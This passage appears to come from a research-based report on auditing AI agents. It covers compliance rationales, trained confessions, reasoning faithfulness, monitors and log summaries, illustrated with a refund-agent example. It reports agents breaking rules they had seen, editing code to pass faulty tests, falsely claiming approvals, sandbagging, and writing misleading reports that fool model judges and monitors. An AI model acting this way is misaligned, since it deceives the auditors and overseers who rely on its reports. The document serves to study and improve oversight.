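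The researchers varied the note's wording and the fine for a violation. Across these combinations, compliance ranged from 43.5% for the worst model to 89.5% for the best. Mentioning a fine sometimes made compliance worse. Gemini 3 Flash always followed the strict version when the note mentioned no fine, but did so only 34% of the time when the note added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400. If "unlikely" means a 20% chance, as the researchers assumed, the expected fine is:

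0.2 × $2,400 = $480

The company would save $2,400 by breaking the rule, so a model that treats the fine as a price will break it. Compliance returned to 100% when the note described an audit as likely and raised the fine to $7,200.

Employees could also persuade the models to break the rule. With milder wording and the small fine, all twelve models complied at most 9% of the time when an employee complained that the certified suppliers were too slow.

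Another model then read 6,743 replies that recommended an uncertified supplier and sorted them by how they treated the rule. The examples here are constructed:

| Class | Treatment of the rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Override | Mentions it and recommends breaking it anyway | "Certification is technically required, but audits are rare, so go with BudgetDirect." |
| Passing mention | Mentions it but does not treat it as a constraint | "Legal sent round a note on the new regulation. BudgetDirect is the best value." |
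| Silent | Never mentions it | "BudgetDirect is cheapest and delivers in two days." |

About 96% of the replies mentioned the rule, and the other 4% broke it without mentioning it. The share of these silent violations ranged from 1.6% for Llama 4 Maverick to 7.4% for Mistral Small, although both were among the most compliant models in the basic tests. A company that chooses a model for its compliance rate may therefore get one whose remaining violations are harder to spot.

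The 96% depends heavily on the test conditions. Without added pressure, between 7% and 27% of each model's violations were silent. When employees applied pressure and the instructions contained no extra order to obey the law, the share fell to between 0% and 5%. Some of the employees' messages mentioned the certification requirement, as an ordinary purchase request would not, and this probably prompted the models to mention it too. But the tests without added pressure included a version of the note that said certification was not mandatory, so some of the silent "violations" in those tests broke no rule.

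The models that sorted the replies also disagreed about which ones were silent. Three of them labelled a sample of 1,000 replies and marked 35, 36 and 54 as silent. They disagreed on 40 replies, so all three can have marked at most 28 of the same replies as silent. The overall rate looks sound, but the differences between the purchasing models rest on fairly few cases, some of them disputed.

An agent that mentions the rule it is breaking may still go undetected, because someone has to read the reply, and the first reader is the employee who wanted cheap toner. An auditor can't find violations just by searching for the word "regulation", because replies that recommend a certified supplier probably contain it too. A passing mention also gives her no argument to assess.

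She doesn't need the rationale to check this rule. If she compares the suppliers' names with a list of certified ones, she will find every violation, including those the rationales don't mention. Omissions do more harm when no field in the log shows whether the agent broke the rule. If the refund agent writes to a courier about the dentist on Mill Lane and its rationale never mentions privacy, nothing in the log would lead an auditor to open that message.

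The rationale "Under $500, so no approval required" fits none of the three classes, because the agent named the rule and claimed to have followed it. Such a claim is more likely than silence to mislead an auditor, because it appears to answer whether the agent followed the rule.

### Claims of compliance after a violation

In *Unfinished-Bench*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested how often agents make such claims. They gave twelve open models office tasks that could not be finished without breaking a rule, such as making a payment that still lacked a signature. Nobody was available to approve an exception. In some runs, the agent also received an automated instruction to keep going until it had finished.

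The agents had usually seen the rules they broke. They committed 1,016 violations when the rule was in an internal document and they were under orders to finish. In 98.3% of these, the rule had appeared on the agent's screen before the agent first used a work tool. In a smaller sample, the agent had written the rule in its reasoning before 87 of 98 violations.

Many of the tools offered an emergency option that skipped the normal check but required the agent to enter a reason. In one run, Gemma 4 12B had to pay a research grant but had only one of the two required signatures. The emergency option was meant for payments that a bank had returned. The model noted this in its reasoning, used the option anyway, and reported that it had paid "as per the documentation". In another run, Muse Glimmer 30B needed a finance chief's signature on a regulatory return. It submitted the return with a note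 falsely stating that he had approved it by e-mail. An auditor who read only the form would see an approval, and would have to look for the e-mail to learn that it didn't exist.

A model judge sorted the agents' final reports on 178 violations:

| What the final report did | Violations |
|---|---|
| Claimed that the agent had complied | 60 |
| Described the action but not that it broke a rule | 49 |
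| Disclosed the violation and justified it | 43 |
| Disclosed the violation | 24 |
| Left the action out | 2 |

The agents disclosed 67 of the 178 violations, or 38%. The sample contains only tasks on which the agent broke the rule when told to keep going and obeyed it otherwise, so the percentage may not hold for violations in general. The purchasing assistants mentioned their rule far more often, perhaps because they only recommended a purchase, which a person still had to make. The office agents had already acted and were reporting to someone who wanted to hear that the work was done.

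Ozer and Nti (2026) compared agents' reasoning with their reports more directly in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*. They wrote 20 small programming tasks, each with five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. An honest agent would leave that test failing and explain why. Two Claude models never cheated in 240 attempts, while five other models cheated in 467 of 600, mostly by changing their code to pass the faulty test.

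Two model judges agreed that the agent's reasoning recognised the conflict in 97% of the 467 cases, but that its report explained the conflict clearly in only 30%. In 34%, the agent recognised the conflict, yet its report either omitted it or implied that the code followed the specification. This varied greatly between models. Gemini 3.6 Flash did this in 98 of its 120 cases, and Kimi K3 in none of its 83. Ozer and Nti designed this analysis after reading the transcripts, so it needs repeating, but the method alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

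Many of the misleading reports were literally true. The agents wrote that all tests passed, and the tests did pass. Other reports disclosed the problem in words that an auditor might not search for, such as "compatibility value". The researchers' keyword search found 95 reports that disclosed the conflict, while the judges found 259 that did so at least partly.

Asking a model beforehand what it would do was no more reliable. GPT-5.6 Sol never chose a dishonest shortcut in 200 hypothetical dilemmas, but then cheated in 103 of 120 programming attempts.

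Requiring agents to write a rationale may not make them behave better. *BAITBENCH* (2026) is a test that plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. In some runs, agents had to judge whether each experiment was valid as they logged it, and add a short justification. They cheated in 56.3% of runs with this requirement and 55.6% without it. A clearer rule had a much larger effect in the programming study. When Ozer and Nti added a sentence telling agents to follow the specification and report any conflict, agents cheated in none of the 280 attempts. A company that wants fewer violations should therefore start by clarifying the rule, and require rationales for the information they give auditors.

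### Training a model to confess

The agents in these studies had received no special training to report on themselves. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to provide it, using a version of GPT-5 Thinking. The model answers the user as usual, and a further message then asks it for a confession with three parts:

- a list of all the instructions the answer should have followed, including unstated ones;
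- an assessment of whether the answer followed each one; and
- a list of uncertainties and difficult judgment calls.

During training, a separate reward model scores the confession for honesty, and this score never affects the reward for the answer. So if a model cheats on a task and admits it, it keeps the reward for cheating and earns another for the admission.

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that under this arrangement honesty is the easier strategy. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem properly and a 50% chance of fooling the tests. If only passing the tests earns a reward, it will learn to fool them. When it confesses, let *p* be the chance that the reward model accepts an honest admission, and *q* the chance that it accepts a false denial. Honesty pays better whenever:

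p > q

Barak and colleagues expect *p* to be high because the model can point to the line of code it used to cheat on the tests, which a judge can easily check, while a false denial requires a convincing story. Honesty is therefore still the better strategy even if the judge is fairly easy to fool, as long as the judge accepts lies less often than it accepts the truth.

They tested this with a deliberately weak judge that was bad at counting. The model had to write letters in which sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. During training, it learned to write "(12)" after sentences of other lengths, and the judge missed more and more of the errors. The same judge scored the model's confessions, yet these became more accurate until the model admitted nearly every failure. This is good evidence for the argument, but the case is a favourable one, because anyone can verify a word count once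 the model has pointed to the sentence. It is harder to check whether two refunds on one order were really a single payment.

Averaged across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, OpenAI puts the chance that the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess at 4.4%. This is a share of all cases, not of violations. If the model breaks an instruction in a fraction *v* of cases, the share of violations it fails to confess is:

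0.044 ÷ v

The model would be hiding or missing about 9% of its violations if it broke instructions half the time, but 22% if it did so a fifth of the time. An auditor needs to know this percentage because it is the share of violations she would miss by relying on confessions.

Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. When the model had misbehaved, the trained version was more likely to state plainly that it had broken an instruction. It was less likely to do so in one test, where the model learned that a high score would prevent its release and sometimes gave wrong answers on purpose. After training, it often admitted that its answers were wrong but not that it had been avoiding a high score. An auditor of the refund agent could face the same problem if the agent admitted making two payments without explaining why it had split them.

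The training may not have made the model more honest. GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well without it, and a check of the untrained model's missed confessions found no deliberate omissions. The training may only have taught the model to write more thorough reports. Such reports would still help an auditor, but they would not show that the method works on a model that is trying to hide something.

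### What a confession can miss

According to OpenAI, nearly all the missed confessions happened because the model was confused about an instruction or had not noticed its mistake. *Spilling the Beans* (2025), another study of trained self-reports, suggests why this is hard to fix. The researchers chose difficult questions that a model consistently answered wrongly, usually with the same wrong answer. They trained one version of the model to admit errors as judged by the truth, and another to admit errors as judged by what it apparently believed. Honesty on other tasks mostly did not improve in the first version but improved substantially in the second.

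An auditor can therefore use a confession to learn what the model believes it did, which may differ from what it actually did. If the refund agent thinks the $500 limit applies to each payment, it can honestly report that it followed every instruction on order 4417. The auditor would still learn how the agent interpreted the limit if the confession included that interpretation.

Barak and colleagues also concede that a model may answer people's questions honestly without revealing problems they did not think to ask about. OpenAI's format reduces this risk by having the model write its own list of instructions, but a model that never considered the total refunded on an order is unlikely to list it.

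Commenters on the post by Barak, Wu and colleagues raised a more serious objection. Human feedback and automatic checks can reward only what they detect, so a model might learn to confess whatever a human checker would have noticed and report that everything else was fine. During training, this would look the same as honesty. The argument that admissions are easy to verify does not help here, because the model has not admitted the remaining violations, and checking a report of "no violations" is as hard as auditing the original work.

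Another commenter replied that models cope well with imperfect feedback. If a model already tends to report honestly, training might strengthen that tendency even when some of the rewards are wrong. The first group answered that random errors may cancel out, but these errors all favour predicting what the checker would say. The confession experiments can't settle this, because researchers can count missed confessions only for violations they know about. Researchers could test it by planting violations that they can detect but the training judge cannot.

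Other work gives some reason for optimism about self-reports. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) trained models to make choices based on randomly generated preferences, then asked them to describe those preferences. A sufficiently large model became fairly accurate without any training in self-reporting. However, describing a preference is simpler than admitting a violation, and the models had no obvious reason to lie.

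*Split Personality Training* (2026) proposes using a separate add-on for honest reporting. Its developers train a small add-on to the model, switch it off while the model works, and switch it on to review the result. Training the add-on cannot change how the main model behaves, so a safety team can train it to flag possible violations as readily as they like. OpenAI's method trains the same network to answer and to confess, so training for better confessions could in theory make the ordinary answers worse.

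### Whether the reasoning drives the action

Wilbur Ross's memo on the census question gave an adequate reason that was not his real one, and an agent's rationale could do the same. Researchers call a reasoning trace faithful if it reflects the information the model relied on. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes faithfulness from correctness. A trace can accurately reflect mistaken reasoning or present a good argument that the model didn't use.

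One way to test faithfulness is to change an agent's stated reasoning and see whether its action changes. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers created 396 mismatched pairs, each combining the situation from one decision with part of the reasoning from another in which the agent had acted differently. When most of that reasoning was included, the model's preferred action matched it in 68.9% of pairs, so the reasoning evidently had some influence on the action.

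*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) shows that the part of the reasoning that influences a model's decision may not be the part an auditor would look at. Two small models had to move files but leave locked ones alone. When the models wrote their own reasoning, the researchers saw neither of them move the locked file. When the researchers gave them reasoning written for a version of the task in which the file was unlocked, one model moved it in 43 of 114 cases and the other in 41 of 104. But when the researchers changed only the sentences that stated whether the file was locked, the decision changed just once.

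In this experiment, the rest of the reasoning mattered far more than sentences like "The file is unlocked, so I may move it," which look like the reason for the action. Compliance rationales consist mostly of such sentences, so a short rationale extracted from a long trace could be accurate and still leave out what led to the decision.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews several other experiments in which researchers slipped a hint into a question, and the model often used it without mentioning it. The review also cites work suggesting that reasoning traces are more faithful when the model needs to write its reasoning out to reach the answer. Explanations of easy decisions are therefore the least likely to be faithful. An agent can compare $300 with $500 without writing anything out, so its explanation is easy to produce and may have little to do with the decision.

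A model's written reasoning also may not show when it reached its answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compared when nine open models settled on an answer internally with when that answer appeared in the text. The two often differed, most commonly because the model kept writing out reasoning after it had settled. Some of that later text may still have been useful, because the paper's method detects when a model commits to an answer but does not capture its full internal state.

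Asking the model which reasoning mattered may not help either. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports that models fail to acknowledge reasoning that affected their answers. A model's self-report about its reasoning trace can therefore be wrong even when the trace itself is faithful.

A model may also write no reasoning at all. OpenAI found that confessions still worked in that case, which is one of the main arguments for them. As models become able to solve harder problems without written reasoning, a trace that doesn't mention splitting a payment will be weaker evidence that the model didn't consider it. Barak and colleagues regard traces and confessions as complementary. When they gave a monitoring model confessions instead of traces, it often did worse, though in some tests the confessions helped. Some of the tests were poorly suited to confessions because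 they measured the influence of things like hints, not whether the model had done anything wrong.

### Judges that believe the agent

Even an unfaithful rationale would do limited harm if its readers checked it against the agent's actions. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) tested whether AI judges do this. The researchers rewrote the agents' reasoning in 800 web-browsing runs but left every action and screenshot unchanged, so any change in the verdict must have come from the rewritten reasoning.

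In one run, the user wanted to check in to a hotel on 30 March, but the agent clicked on 31 March. The judge correctly marked the run as a failure. When the agent's reasoning was rewritten to claim that the site had confirmed the right date, the judge changed its verdict to success, even though its input still included the agent's click.

False claims of progress misled the judges more than a confident tone did. They added about 27 percentage points to the share of failed runs that GPT-4o accepted. Warning GPT-4o not to trust the agent's reasoning cut this increase to 18 points. Letting judges reason for longer, or taking a majority vote, also helped somewhat. The judges were models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be harder to mislead.

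Hiding the reasoning from the judge removes the problem, but it also led judges to recognise fewer of the runs that had really succeeded, by up to 13 points for one model, probably because the reasoning helped them understand what the agent was doing. As a compromise, an auditor could have the judge reach a first verdict from the actions and results, then read the reasoning and decide again. She could examine by hand every case in which the verdict changed.

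### Rewarding rationales in training

The danger grows if a developer uses such a judge to train the agent. A judge that scores runs higher for reassuring explanations will reward the agent for writing them, whether or not its behaviour improves. *Gaming the Judge* warns of this and cites an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025) in which models trained against a monitor that read their reasoning learned to obscure misbehaviour. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* likewise cites a study in which models trained under such monitoring wrote harmless-looking traces while doing harmful things.

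A company could create this pressure without intending to. Suppose it requires a rationale for every refund, has a model grade each one for compliance, and trains the next version of the agent on the highest-graded runs. An agent that writes "two payments, to stay under the limit" will get a low grade. The company hopes the next version will stop splitting payments, but that version could equally learn to stop mentioning them, and compliance scores would rise either way. Leaving out the mention may be easier to learn, since the agent can still split payments to finish the task and please the customer.

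OpenAI rewards honesty separately, so the model loses no reward by admitting a violation. The same principle could apply to compliance rationales written at the time of the action, but it would be harder to follow. A confession comes after the answer in a separate message, so a developer can easily keep it from the answer's grader. A rationale sits beside the action in the log, so the developer would have to remove it before grading the run.

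The separation must also apply to decisions made outside the training software. If a company keeps only the model versions that rarely confess, it selects against confession even if it never penalised an individual one. Aviation's reporting system depends on the same protection.

Rewarding honesty also requires some way to recognise it. For order 4417, a developer could ask the agent how much it had already refunded and check the answer against the payment records. The agent would earn the honesty reward for writing "$300 already refunded" whether or not the second payment was allowed. The agent's stated motive for splitting the payment would be much harder to score, because the payment records don't show why the agent split it.

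## Checking stored records against rules written later

When an agent writes a compliance rationale, it can only address the rules it knows about at the time. Suppose the shop's managers discover order 4417 and decide that the $500 limit applies to the total refunded on an order. They can't use the stored rationales to count how many earlier orders went over the limit, because each rationale compares a single payment with $500. Somebody has to go back through the old runs, and do it again whenever the managers write another rule.

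Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Policy Violations*, explain why checks made at the time cannot fill this gap. In one example, three $90 purchases together exceed a $250 daily limit, much as the two refunds together exceed $500. A system that checks each purchase separately will miss this, however accurate it is. Kurady and colleagues recommend recalculating such totals from the original records, not from figures that earlier steps passed along.

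A script like the nightly refund check can do this. But if a rule depends on what the customer asked for, a person or a model has to read the run. A long run takes up tens of thousands of tokens, the word fragments that models read, and suppliers charge by the token.

### A summary written before the rule

*Write Once, Check Many* (Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that uses less compute. A writer model reads each stored run once and summarizes the facts. It sees no rules and is instructed not to judge whether anything was allowed or suspicious. When a rule arrives later, a reader model receives the rule and the summary, but not the transcript, and returns a verdict and a suspicion score from 1 to 10. If the summary contained a verdict, the reader might copy a judgment made before the rule existed.

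The main version of the summary is a chronological account of about 1,100 tokens that gives each action's target, identifiers, amounts and outcome. Another version has seven fixed sections, including a list of actions and the user's stated constraints. Gemma 4 12B, a small open model, both wrote and read the summaries. For comparison, it and the larger Gemma 4 31B reread the full transcript for every rule.

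The experiment used 900 runs, 300 from each of three benchmarks. SHADE-Arena gives agents everyday work with e-mail, files and bookings, and in half of the selected runs the agent also completed a hidden side task. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline and a shop. τ²-bench simulates a phone company's support desk, where customers can change settings themselves. Scripts used the tool results to determine whether each run had broken each rule, so the correct answers did not depend on a model's judgment.

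| Kind of rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Single action | Complete no purchase or reservation, followed by the names of the tools that count |
| Paraphrase | The same rule in ordinary words, without the tool names |
| Combined facts | Send no e-mail to an address the user never mentioned |
| Contrasting pair | Make no purchase above a limit, set one cent above the largest purchase in one version and one cent below it in the other |

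Nagarajan and colleagues measured accuracy by AUC, the area under a curve that plots violations caught against false alarms. This area equals the chance that a reader gives a randomly chosen violating run a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen compliant one, with ties counting as half. Suppose two violating runs score 8 and 3, and two compliant runs score 5 and 1. The violating run scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect reader would get 1.

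### How well the summaries worked

The first three kinds of rule made up eight sets. Each figure is the average AUC for the rules in a set:

| Rule set | 12B reading the summary | 12B rereading | 31B rereading | 12B reading a script's extract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHADE-Arena, single action | 0.882 | 0.881 | 0.923 | 0.802 |
| SHADE-Arena, paraphrase | 0.891 | 0.836 | 0.898 | 0.800 |
| SHADE-Arena, combined facts | 0.777 | 0.706 | 0.713 | 0.624 |
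| τ-bench, single action | 0.938 | 0.830 | 0.929 | 0.963 |
| τ-bench, paraphrase | 0.920 | 0.769 | 0.829 | 0.932 |
| τ-bench, combined facts | 0.825 | 0.823 | 0.905 | 0.496 |
| τ²-bench, single action | 0.979 | 0.971 | 0.992 | 0.994 |
| τ²-bench, paraphrase | 0.966 | 0.816 | 0.969 | 0.980 |

On all eight sets, the 12B model did at least as well with the summary as it did when rereading the transcripts. The summary's advantage was statistically significant on four: the combined rules on SHADE-Arena, the paraphrases on τ-bench and τ²-bench, and the single-action rules on τ-bench. Removing the tool names from a rule barely affected the model's performance with the summary but hurt it when the model reread transcripts, which is encouraging for companies whose managers write rules in ordinary English.

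Most of the summary reader's lead on SHADE-Arena's combined rules came from the rule about e-mailing people the user hadn't mentioned, on which it scored 0.840 and the larger model scored 0.630. The $100 cap on total payments was a weak test, because 28 of the 31 runs with a payment tool broke it. τ-bench's similar cap is a better test. Among the 101 runs in which the agent charged or refunded something, the summary reader scored 0.751 and the larger model scored 0.940 when rereading. These scores are another reason to calculate refund totals with a script.

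The contrasting pairs tested whether readers noticed a small change to a rule. When the change reversed the correct answer, the summary reader got both versions right for 88% of pairs, the same model rereading for 60%, and the larger model for 92%. When the change should not have affected the answer, the summary reader got both versions right for 74% of pairs and the same model rereading for 86%.

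Much of the benefit probably comes from giving a small model less to read. Adding the full action log to the summary lowered the score on SHADE-Arena's combined rules from 0.777 to 0.691. When Nagarajan and colleagues made the 12B model list the relevant actions before judging a full transcript, they no longer found a significant difference between rereading and the summary, but the model has to repeat that work for every rule. They did not test a frontier model on the transcripts, so a company that can afford one might get better results by rereading.

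### When the summary pays for itself

Writing the summary costs more than a single check, so the saving depends on how many rules arrive later. Let *W* be the tokens needed to write a summary, *T* the tokens for one check of the transcript, and *S* the tokens for one check of the summary. After *k* checks, the summary is cheaper if:

W + kS < kT, or k > W ÷ (T − S)

On SHADE-Arena, the writer read 29,966 tokens and wrote 1,894, so *W* is 31,860. One check of the transcript took 30,051 tokens and one check of the summary about 2,100:

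k > 31,860 ÷ (30,051 − 2,100) ≈ 1.14

The summary therefore uses more tokens than rereading if only one rule is checked, but fewer if two or more are. Eight checks took 48,800 tokens per run, including writing the summary, which is about one fifth of the 240,400 needed for rereading. Suppliers usually charge more for tokens a model writes than for those it reads. If written tokens are priced four times as high, eight checks using the summary still cost less than a quarter as much as rereading. The saving is smaller for short conversations. On τ²-bench, the summary used fewer tokens overall only from the third check, and at the fourfold price it was cheaper only from the fifth.

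These figures assume that the rules arrive one at a time. If a company has ten rules ready at once, it can put them all into one request and read each transcript only once. In a separate test with ten rules, this was about as accurate as using summaries and cost about the same.

### Few false alarms, but many misses

AUC measures how well a reader ranks runs, but an auditor has to decide which ones to open. The 12B model's plain verdicts on full transcripts did not help with that decision. On the rule about unmentioned recipients, the model missed 6 of 93 violations but also flagged 198 of 207 compliant runs.

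Nagarajan and colleagues therefore set a suspicion threshold for each rule on half the runs, aiming for false alarms on at most 10% of compliant runs, and tested it on the other half. If 20 runs in 1,000 broke a rule like SHADE-Arena's combined ones, their average rates would give roughly this:

| Reader | Violations found, of 20 | Compliant runs flagged, of 980 |
|---|---|---|
| 12B reading the summary | 12 | 48 |
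| 31B rereading | 9 | 29 |
| 12B rereading | 1 | 16 |

An auditor using summaries would open 60 runs, a reasonable day's work, and find 12 of the 20 violations. Single-action rules were easier to check. On SHADE-Arena, the summary reader found 78% of the violations of these rules and the larger model found 84%, both with false alarms on under 2% of compliant runs. No method found more than a third of the violations of a rule against copying an unmentioned address into a spreadsheet. A clean result from any of these readers is weak evidence that the agent complied.

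### What the summaries lost

The method failed on long outputs. In 159 further runs, agents operated a computer, and a model looked for hidden misconduct of the kinds the benchmark describes. The model scored 0.770 when it read summaries and 0.896 when it reread the full transcripts. Most of the evidence was in file contents and command outputs, which a short summary leaves out. Adding the raw record of every action that changed something raised the seven-section summary's score from 0.743 to 0.855, but made it almost as long as the full transcript.

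Nagarajan and colleagues examined 20 of these runs that rereading caught but the reader of the seven-section summary missed. In eight, the summary lacked the evidence. In six others, the summary included the evidence but the reader overlooked it, so better-written summaries would solve only part of the problem.

The summary reader did even worse on rules about the content of messages. One rule forbade sending somebody's private information to anyone else, and another forbade transactions or data sharing the user hadn't requested. The summary reader averaged 0.559, barely better than guessing, while the same model reached 0.685 when rereading. The summary reader gave the lowest suspicion score to 36 of the 43 runs that broke the privacy rule. Similarly, a summary such as "wrote to the courier about a delivery" would not reveal that the message described the dentist on Mill Lane.

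Some summaries also left out who had acted. On τ²-bench, customers sometimes switched on roaming themselves, which one rule forbade the agent to do. In 14 compliant runs, the summary included the customer's action but not who took it. The reader wrongly flagged 12 of these runs, but none of the other 247 compliant ones, so an auditor who relied on the summaries would have blamed the agent for customers' actions. The larger model made no such mistakes on the transcripts of these runs.

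For single-action rules, a simple script often did better than the writer model. The script listed each tool call with any addresses, amounts, account numbers and file names it could find, and the 12B model then read the list. This method scored highest on both customer-service benchmarks. The τ-bench comparison gives the script an advantage, because in half the runs it had tool arguments that the writer model never saw. On τ²-bench both had the same arguments, and the script still scored slightly higher. Seven checks on τ-bench used about 3,100 tokens with the script's list, against 13,700 with the writer model's summary.

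The script's list left out the user's messages and scored no better than chance on τ-bench's combined rules. It also did worse than the summary on SHADE-Arena, whose logs record tool names but not arguments. A company with well-structured logs could use the script's list for rules about a single action and the summary for rules that also depend on the request.

### What must survive if the transcript goes

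A summary is useful later only if it keeps each action with its details. Nagarajan and colleagues checked 611 successful actions that involved a recipient, an amount or a named file. The chronological summaries kept that detail beside the action in 71% of cases, while the seven-section summaries did so in 30%. Training the writer on better examples raised the seven-section figure to 57%. Most losses came from combining repeated actions into a count, such as "ten tickets booked".

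That habit would ruin the shop's check. "Issued two refunds on order 4417" is accurate and concise, but nobody could calculate $600 from it. The summary needs a separate entry for each payment, showing the order number, amount, time, result and who made it. It should also include the customer's request. The writer's instructions in the experiment didn't explicitly ask for this, though several rules depended on it.

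The list of actions is the most important part to keep if space is short. When Nagarajan and colleagues removed it from summaries by their trained writers, the AUC on single-action rules fell from 0.901 to 0.685. Removing the opening overview or the description of the surroundings did no harm. The agent's own rationale may also be worth keeping, but it should be recorded as the agent's statement because it can be false.

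If the shop keeps the transcript, it can rewrite a summary that turns out to have omitted something. Once it deletes the transcript, every later check has to work without the missing information. Summarising the summary to save space would lose more information. Kurady and colleagues call a similar process "context collapse", in which each step accurately summarises its input but the result drifts from the original. Nagarajan and colleagues recommend keeping the raw transcripts and having a person read them before any decision with serious consequences.

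Keeping only summaries does not remove the privacy problem, because a useful summary contains names, addresses and amounts and needs the same access controls as the transcript. The experiment also did not include agents that try to make the summary writer leave things out. An agent that knew its runs would be summarised might hide a forbidden action among hundreds of routine ones.

### Why a passing score is not enough

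Companies that test agents often record only whether the agent passed or failed. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that such scores can mislead in three ways. An agent may pass by finding the answer online, or fail because a tool was broken. Even an accurate score may not predict how the agent will do in ordinary use. A passing score can also hide harmful steps the agent took to reach a correct result. In one study they cite, web agents broke a written policy in nearly 40% of the tasks they completed successfully.

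Kirgis and colleagues' main case is the airline part of τ-bench. They read the logs of 13 models and judged 25 of the 50 tasks to be flawed. In nine, the expected answer conflicted with the airline's written policy, so an agent could fail by following the policy. The others had ambiguous instructions, or errors in the database or the grading. They measured how often an agent would succeed at a task five times out of five. Without the flawed tasks, the average rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies an average of only 1.6% on the flawed ones. Removing these tasks was bound to raise the average, because the search began with tasks that almost every agent failed. The correction also depends on their manual review of each task. These flaws do not affect the summary experiment, which ignored the benchmark's grades and took its answers from what the agents did.

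The logs also showed differences that weren't visible in the scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo scored similarly, but simulated customers were about four times as likely to talk GPT-4 Turbo into giving an improper credit, refund or upgrade. That difference would matter more to a company choosing a refund agent than a few points on the benchmark.

One objection is that nobody can read millions of tokens by hand, and AI readers make mistakes too. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one kind of behaviour in a finished log is easier than doing the original task. Their results support this only in part. Two AI judges found 23 and 24 of the 25 flawed tasks, but also rejected 12 and 9 of the sound ones. Human reviewers also disagreed. An earlier review at Amazon reached the same verdict on only 41 of the 50 tasks.

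The field lacks a standard procedure for log analysis, according to Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), who propose one in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*. UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, helped build Inspect Scout, an open-source tool that uses models to search transcripts. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) used Inspect Scout to look for four kinds of flaw and confirmed problems in five benchmarks. GPT-5.4 caught an estimated 93% of the runs in which an agent could have guessed the answer, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught only 17% of the runs with broken tools. The human graders could see the models' findings, which may have made them more likely to agree with the models.

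Some of the false alarms came from missing context. In one benchmark, agents had to install the software they needed, but the models reading the transcripts lacked this information and reported the missing software as a fault. An auditor who keeps a refund agent's transcripts but loses its instructions could similarly report a refund as improper when the policy in force that day allowed it.

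## A record template, retention periods and audit samples

Before it knows which refunds will cause trouble, a shop that runs a refund agent has to decide what to record, how long to keep the records and how many of them to check. Courts, accident investigators and financial regulators have made these choices for their own records, but for different purposes.

### The cases side by side

| Record | Who writes it, and when | Does it give reasons? | How long it lasts | Main readers | Is candour protected? |
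|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for a government decision | The official, when deciding | Yes | Varies by agency | The person affected; judges | No; the reasons bind the agency |
| Airliner's flight data | The aircraft, continuously | No | 25 hours | Accident investigators; airlines | Not relevant |
| Cockpit sound | Microphones, continuously | Only what pilots say aloud | 2 hours, rising to 25 | Accident investigators | Largely |
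| High-frequency share order (EU) | The trading firm, just after submitting it | No | Five years | Regulators | No |
| Refusal of a consumer loan (US) | The lender, after deciding | The principal ones | 25 months | The applicant; regulators | No |
| Log of a high-risk AI system (EU, from December 2027) | The system, as it runs | Not required | At least six months | The companies involved; regulators | No |
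| The refund agent's log | The harness and the agent, as it acts | Yes | The shop decides | The shop's auditor | Only if the shop arranges it |

The sharpest conflict is over how to treat someone who gives an honest but damaging reason. American courts hold an agency to the reasons it gave at the time, so an official who knows this has good reason to let lawyers edit his words. Pilots can speak more freely because the FAA may not fine them over a cockpit recording.

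A company that runs an agent can have some of both, because the company answers to the customer and the agent doesn't. Suppose a shop's agent refuses a refund because the order is more than 30 days old, and the customer shows that it isn't. The shop should then make a new decision, as an American agency would have to, rather than defend the refusal by saying that the item looked worn. The shop can still keep rationales away from whoever trains or selects the next version of the agent, so that training doesn't favour versions that leave out their doubts. But a customer's lawyer could still quote a candid rationale in court, so the shop has a motive to record less unless a contract or a regulator requires the record.

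The retention periods also conflict. Two hours of cockpit sound is usually enough after a crash but not after a near miss, and American lenders may delete their records long before applicants lose the right to sue. A shop that copied either period would be using one chosen for a different problem.

### A completed record for order 4417

Here is a constructed record of the second refund, with enough detail for a stranger to check it:

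| Field | Entry | Who wrote it | What could confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action and arguments | Refund tool; order 4417; $300; succeeded at 10:09 | Harness | Bank statement |
| Failed attempts | None | Harness | A separate copy of the model's messages |
| Rule and version | Refund policy, version 6: "A manager must approve any refund above $500" | Policy database | The finance department's dated copy |
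| System in force | Model version, instructions and settings | Harness | Change log |
| Facts relied on | Customer at 10:07: "The second lamp is cracked too." Order database: two lamps at $300 each | Chat system; order database | The returned lamps |
| How the agent read the rule | "The limit applies to each payment" | Agent's word only | Nothing |
| Alternatives or doubts | "None" | Agent's word only | Nothing |
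| Approval | None requested | Approval system | Numbered list of approvals |
| Related actions | $300 refund on the same order at 10:02; total $600 | Software, from payment records | Bank statement |
| Rationale | "Under $500, so no approval required" | Agent's word only | The amount confirms the sum, but not the motive |

The related actions expose the problem because software found both payments by their order number and added them up. The $600 total doesn't show whether the agent split a payment on purpose, but the customer's message helps with that question because it arrived after the first refund. If she had reported both lamps at 10:01, the same two payments would look much more like an attempt to avoid the limit. The agent's reading of the rule is also useful, even though nobody can confirm it, because it shows the managers which sentence to rewrite if they meant the limit to cover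 the whole order.

If a manager had given approval, it should have named the order and the amount, as the grants in Zhao's e-mail example name the recipient and the file.

The record could also link a refund to any stored belief that led to it, as in Ren and colleagues' Nvidia example. If the agent had stored a false belief, such as "this lamp has been recalled", the shop could then find every refund the agent paid because of it.

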